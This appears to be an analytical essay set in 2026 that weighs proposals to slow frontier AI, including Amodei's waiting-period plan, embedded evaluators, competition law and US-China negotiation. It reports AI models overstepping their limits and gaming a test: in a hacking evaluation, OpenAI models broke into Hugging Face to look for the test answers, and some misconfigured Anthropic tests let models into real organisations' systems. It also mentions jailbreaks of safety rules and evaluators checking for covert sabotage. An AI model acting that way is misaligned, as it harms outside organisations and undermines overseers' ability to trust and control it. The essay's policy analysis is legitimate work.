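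A developer that slows down alone may let a competitor build the technology first. This makes catastrophe more likely only if the competitor is more dangerous. Suppose the leader would run a 10% risk of catastrophe at full speed, but could cut it to 5% by taking an extra year. If a competitor overtook it during that year, the risk would be 20%. If the chance of being overtaken is q, the risk from slowing down is 5% + 15% × q, so slowing down is safer as long as q is less than a third.

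If the rival's risk of causing a catastrophe were 10%, the same as the leader's at full speed, the leader would reduce the overall risk by slowing down, unless the rival was certain to overtake. Some people would still prefer the leader to win the race, for instance because they fear what an authoritarian government would do with superintelligence. They should say so, because that argument is about who would hold power, not who would build AI more safely.

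How long the leading country can safely wait depends on how far ahead it is. Gan uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leader is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. The group also estimates that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at almost everything. A year's delay would extend this to 30 months.

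Gan then asks whether 30 months is enough to keep the risk of catastrophe to about 1% a month. Without new safety research, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous. If the developer put all its computing power into safety research, the danger would halve every 2.9 months, so it would take about 17 months to make the system safe enough. The plan therefore looks feasible, though the developer also needs time and computing power to build the system. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

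Bostrom thinks a leader that uses up its advantage in this way avoids many of the problems of a compulsory pause. This approach doesn't need a new regulator, and it ends naturally when a competitor catches up. But he says that it isn't clear who is ahead, and that any lead is probably only a few months. A government ban could last longer, but it might exempt military projects and so make AI development more secretive. An international ban could push the work into countries that refused to sign or into hidden laboratories, unless inspectors could find it.

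Companies can feel forced to race even when they would all be better off if nobody did. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, once the market is large enough, firms race to build general AI even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed. Giving each firm more resources always brings general AI sooner, but whether it also makes general AI more dangerous depends on the size of the market. Mergers, limits on resources or binding commitments to hold back can leave society better off.

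Any developer can cite the threat from rivals to justify going faster, including developers that their competitors consider reckless. OpenAI was a leading developer when its models escaped and attacked another company, so being ahead doesn't show that a developer is careful. The threat from rivals is a strong objection to a careful developer stopping alone for longer than its lead, but a much weaker one to a shorter delay or a limit that also binds the rivals.

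## Proposals to slow advanced AI, tested premise by premise

Most of the people who proposed slowing AI in 2026 wanted limits that would bind rivals too. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI capabilities are improving faster than safeguards and institutions can keep up.
2. People would use extra time well.
3. The extra time would be worth more than the delay cost.
4. Companies and governments are able to slow AI down.

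All four premises have to be true of the same slowdown. A ten-year halt might give safety researchers all the time they need but be impossible to arrange. A company can easily wait two weeks, but it may not learn much in that time.

### What each proposal would slow

The pause proposed in the 2023 open letter would have delayed stronger AI without necessarily slowing progress afterwards. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett suggested tying pauses to evidence instead. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together whenever a model failed.

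The proposals of 2026 are mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds successively better AI. In June, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro warned that this could come soon and urged a temporary slowdown, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but not for a slowdown itself, in case automated research makes AI progress accelerate out of control.

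In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly and proposed three steps. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models throughout.

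Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in November. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, submit to outside testing and accept embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from growing out of control. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait that exempts safety research. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

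On the day that essay appeared, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: AI that people can monitor and stop, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" on these aims in November 2027.

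| Proposal | Main request | Speed it would lower |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Six months without training stronger models | Arrival is later, but takeoff may be as fast |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Tools for slowing automated AI research | Takeoff, if anyone uses the tools |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Evaluators, then agreed limits | The rate at which capabilities improve |
| Amodei, November 2026 | A wait before a new model helps build the next | Takeoff |
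| Burnham, November 2026 | International rules on control and openness | None directly, though checks could delay some models |

According to *Šéf Anthropicu varuje*, an article on the Czech site SMARTmania, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and suspend development of advanced models until a new federal regulator exists.

### Are safeguards falling behind?

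AI has clearly sped up the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. More code doesn't mean proportionally more progress, though. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI only about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Safeguards have improved as well. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the British institute's testers needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) in a later generation of models as in an earlier one, several hours instead of minutes. But the testers still got past the protections of every system they tried, and a determined attacker could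 spend that long too.

By November 2026 the same institute was more worried. It wrote in a letter to Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes the institute's view that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though the institute said it was highly uncertain about this.

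No malicious user was involved in the attack on Hugging Face, so better protection against jailbreaks wouldn't have prevented it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had made one of them less likely to refuse. The models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own safety tests. SMARTmania reports that Anthropic found three cases in which a badly configured test had let a model into a real organisation's systems, apparently while the model treated this as part of the exercise. That is about one test in 47,000, but the companies run a great many tests.

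Institutions are slower still. In June, Amodei compared them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. METR has found that the length of task AI can reliably complete doubles about every four months. If that continues, the length will grow eightfold before leaders meet at Burnham's summit, which is a year away. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long.

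The best-known sceptic is David Sacks, a technology investor who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and now chairs his council of science advisers. In June, he compared the alarm about AI to alarm about climate change and said there was very little evidence for it (Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack six weeks later. In September, Sacks said he would support the companies slowing down if their unreleased models were frightening enough.

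There is better evidence that safeguards are inadequate than that they are falling further behind, because nobody measures capabilities and safeguards on the same scale. AI can also speed up safety research. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes an experiment on an open problem in AI safety, in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time. If most safety research were like this, the gap might not grow. But AI makes the fastest progress on problems where ideas can be tested with a score, and there is no such score for whether a model would act against its developers once it could do so without consequences.

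### What would an extra year buy?

On the second premise, Amodei argues in his September essay that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before AI became critically capable, and developers used it to work on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thinks a pause in 2023 would not have achieved much because models were too weak. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the extra time for alignment, testing, more careful operations and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

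The recent history of interpretability suggests how much two years of research can achieve. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that in 2023 researchers studying a tiny network found combinations of neurons that seemed to stand for particular concepts. The field received tens of millions of dollars. By 2024–25, the methods had failed on real language models, and different teams' maps of the same model conflicted. For practical jobs such as detecting lies, the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods.

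This supports Amodei's view that research on weak models doesn't carry over well to strong ones. But it also means two years spent studying 2026's models might teach researchers little about much stronger successors. The field has since become more hopeful. In October 2026, the interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata argued that networks may be far easier to understand than people had assumed. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* says he may be wrong and that the field is still very far from a solution.

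Two years of safety work removes 19% of the risk if each year's work removes 10% of what remains, and 75% if it removes half. Only the 75% cut could be called a great reduction, and the only reason Amodei gives to expect one rate rather than the other is that current models offer a lot to study. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that competent operations and moderate caution can make the risk very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks developers need many years, even with AI helping them.

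Past delays have been much shorter, and companies mostly used them for repairs. When OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack, it locked away the model responsible and tightened the security of its research systems. Anthropic held back Mythos so that other organisations could fix their software, and they made some progress despite the backlog. Anthropic is using its current six-week delay to protect its next model from theft and improve the model's alignment, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

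A delay is less useful when nobody explains it, because a developer that doesn't know what the government is worried about can't use the time to fix it. In June, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. The company couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that it got about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics.

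These cases show that companies can find useful work to do in a few weeks. They are poor evidence that a year or two would be enough to align much more capable AI, because alignment, unlike securing a server, is not a familiar engineering task.

### How much time the proposals would gain

Olle Häggström thinks Amodei's proposals are far too weak. He first compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was suggesting that they slow to 50 when they should stop. After Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, Häggström changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

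Häggström supposes that self-improvement takes six more generations of models to reach the critical point. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. With the proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, the total would be 12 to 18 months, close to Amodei's extra year or two.

That is an upper limit, because developers can keep using the previous model to improve the next one while they wait. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, has modelled this. It estimates that the legal wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, on the generous assumption that the wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about 3.5 to 5 months later. A 14-day wait would delay the two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week delay in pretraining slows overall progress by only two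 or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The estimates come from forecasters' models and are very uncertain. But even five months is less than half the shorter period that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk. A regulator would have to extend the wait considerably, as Amodei's outline would allow, or combine it with other limits.

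A wait lets people study the new model before it helps build another, an advantage that Häggström's comparison leaves out. Whether this justifies continuing development depends on how much people can learn from studying the model, and Häggström and Lifland both think they can learn too little.

### Time for researchers and time for everyone else

Amodei asks for time mainly so that researchers can make AI safe. He devotes one sentence of his September essay to the rest of society, welcoming more time for public deliberation. The employees wrote that "society at large" might need to buy time, but the uses they listed were addressing risks, developing security measures and strengthening oversight.

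Others have focused more on whether society can adapt in time. After the employees published their statement, Anthropic said the world needed ways to pace AI "so society can prepare" (Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*). Sam Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Commenting on the employees' statement, Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, said society might not be ready for the rate of progress.

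Researchers and the public need different parts of AI development to slow down. Amodei's waiting period would restrict how a developer uses a new model internally, but the developer could still sell the model on its first day. A hospital would get no extra time to prepare for that model, though later ones would take longer to arrive. If the developer instead withheld the model from the public, the hospital would have more time to prepare, but the developer could meanwhile use the model to build a stronger one. Anthropic is currently doing some of both, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

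They also need different amounts of time. In five months, a hospital could replace some old software and train its staff to recognise fraudulent messages. But Lehr and Restrepo estimate that it took about 15 years for half of the workers in automated routine jobs to be replaced or find other work. American states took decades to pass laws on industrial accidents. None of the proposals would delay AI for nearly that long, except perhaps the Sanders and Casar bill. The case for pacing AI to help society adapt is therefore much stronger for computer security than for employment.

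Someone would also have to organise the deliberation that extra time allows. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes that a citizens' assembly should decide how fast to go. The assembly would be representative of the world's population and independent of companies and governments. This would answer the complaint that AI companies are choosing the speed for everyone else. But an assembly would take months to select and inform, and governments would still have to enforce its decision.

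### What a few months would cost

Counting only lives, a short delay needs to reduce the risk of extinction only slightly to be worthwhile. If waiting a year would lose as many lives as a 0.77-percentage-point increase in that risk, waiting five months would lose as many as a 0.32-point increase. Amodei takes these losses seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But five months of safety work would save more lives than the delay lost if it cut the risk by more than 0.32 points, which is plausible if the risk is anywhere near as high as many researchers think.

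A slowdown could also give too much power to whoever controls it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would regulate it. Le Pogam also expects rules that only rich companies can afford to follow, which would protect them from competition. After the Democrats won the midterm elections, Sacks predicted a federal department of AI that would use its power over new models to censor them.

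Amodei wants a defined procedure for blocking a model so that officials can't act arbitrarily or in secret, and he didn't propose controls on what models say. A later government could still abuse this power, but the Commerce Department's order in June shows that the government can already block a model at very short notice. Senators from both parties have been negotiating a bill that would let the government stop unsafe releases. It could also restrain officials, because companies could challenge the decision in court.

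### Amodei's stake in the outcome

Amodei leads Anthropic, which every rule he proposes would affect and which was already ahead of most of its rivals when he proposed them. A speed limit that slows all companies equally tends to preserve their ranking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but argues that nobody should trust the industry to police itself. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock market listing.

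Suspicion of Anthropic's motives began before September. Scientific American noted that the company called for a slowdown in June, days after it confidentially filed to go public. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, called it "cost-free" rhetoric about an option the company didn't plan to take. That description is now too harsh, because Anthropic did delay its next model in November. But the delay may not have cost investors much. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The shares had been volatile since the company went public, so one morning's rise is weak evidence.

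Anthropic's record is mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin pointed to deals for $500 billion of computing power and to a revised safety policy that dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. He also cited a draft bill that would have overridden many state AI laws. Amodei replied that Anthropic had delayed Mythos, supported California's SB 53 and refused to sell to Chinese companies. In November he wrote that states should generally be free to pass stricter rules than any federal law.

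Amodei's interests are a poor reason to dismiss the first premise, since the AI Security Institute and many employees of rival companies share his concern. His interests matter more where readers have to rely on his judgement that a year or two would be enough, that 60 to 90 days is the right wait, and that a complete pause would be undesirable. He argues that a safety-minded company can influence its rivals to adopt better practices, and can do so best when it leads the field, but he concedes that a leading company also speeds up the whole field.

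### Can companies slow down together?

Sacks answered Amodei and Altman's calls for coordination with "go ahead". In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that their two companies dominate the frontier, so they can slow it without anyone's permission. He added that they already have commercial reasons to be careful, because customers dislike unpredictable models and a serious cyberattack could expose a company to enormous claims for damages.

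A company can slow down alone, as Anthropic has. But the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in that race. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A rival could use Anthropic's delay to take the lead, which would reduce the safety benefit and make the next delay harder to justify to shareholders.

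An agreement would solve this problem but might be illegal. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, though each could decide to do so on its own. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that they needed an exemption "so you can form a cartel". In the same post, he wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence would be for the two companies to agree not to build it. Such an agreement could violate competition law. Shared safety tests are probably easier to defend in court than a shared limit on the pace of development, and a law that bound every company would remove the need for an agreement.

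Companies would also have to know that their rivals were complying, and embedded evaluators are mainly meant to check this. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised.

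Evaluators with this much access could probably tell whether a company was using a new model for research during a waiting period, but they couldn't make it stop. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks listen to supervisors because governments can punish the banks. Amodei's November outline would make evaluators compulsory and give the government power to block a model, which partly answers Karpf's objection but makes the plan depend on Congress. Sacks also doubts that METR is independent, because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

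A waiting period is also hard to define. It would apply only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a developer might avoid it by improving its models in small steps. Ten improvements of 5% each compound to 63%, even if none of them is significant alone. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research, which inspectors can measure more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe. Companies could still learn to use the same computing power more efficiently, so the limit would slow research but not hold it to a set speed.

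### Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected the slowdown in September. Later that month, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summarised the terms as pressing ahead while the companies police themselves (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sriram Krishnan, a departing White House adviser, had said in the summer that Trump would never support a formal licensing system for AI (Mowshowitz, *AI #176 Part 2*).

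Congress may be more willing. Democrats take control in January and plan a series of AI bills, including one for independent testing of leading models. Trump could veto these, so a law like the one Amodei outlined needs his consent or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. That is less far-fetched than it was a year ago, since Republican leaders have taken part in the Senate negotiations, but nobody has yet agreed on a mandatory wait.

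China is a harder problem, partly because Amodei himself says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Sacks puts the lead at six to nine months. A five-month delay, the top of Lifland's range, would use up 42% to 83% of a six-to-twelve-month lead. A delay of one or two years would use up all of it, unless China also slowed down or fell further behind for other reasons.

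Amodei proposes slowing China by restricting its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, preventing the theft of American models, and stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is more secure than Amodei does, because he doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up. If Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American models, slower American progress would slow them too. Amodei's plan might then work without an agreement, but counting on that dependence is risky for a government that thinks losing the lead would be a disaster.

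The restrictions also make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times accusing Amodei of trying to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The accusation has some basis, since he openly wants to keep the American lead. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should accept a speed limit from a country trying to keep it behind. An offer to relax some restrictions in return for verified limits might be more attractive, but it would give up part of what Amodei thinks makes the slowdown safe.

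Lifland would reverse the order. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they had to go to stay ahead. This plan faces the most serious doubts about feasibility, since a president would have to give up months of a short lead before getting anything in return. But of the two plans, only this one could give researchers the many years Lifland thinks they need.

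Any such deal would need inspections. Evaluators can work inside Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies invited them, but neither country has invited the other's inspectors into its data centres. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* argues that Anthropic is right to warn people but has understated how hard the technology will be to control.

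The two governments took a first step in September. During a Chinese state visit, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a confrontation, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons in 1972.

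Burnham hopes to move faster. The AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered other countries its help. In The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, one commentator imagines Britain as a go-between for the United States and China, while another thinks it would need many more data centres to have much influence. Britain has expertise to offer, and its institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which gets around $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But the United States and China both belong to the G20, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.
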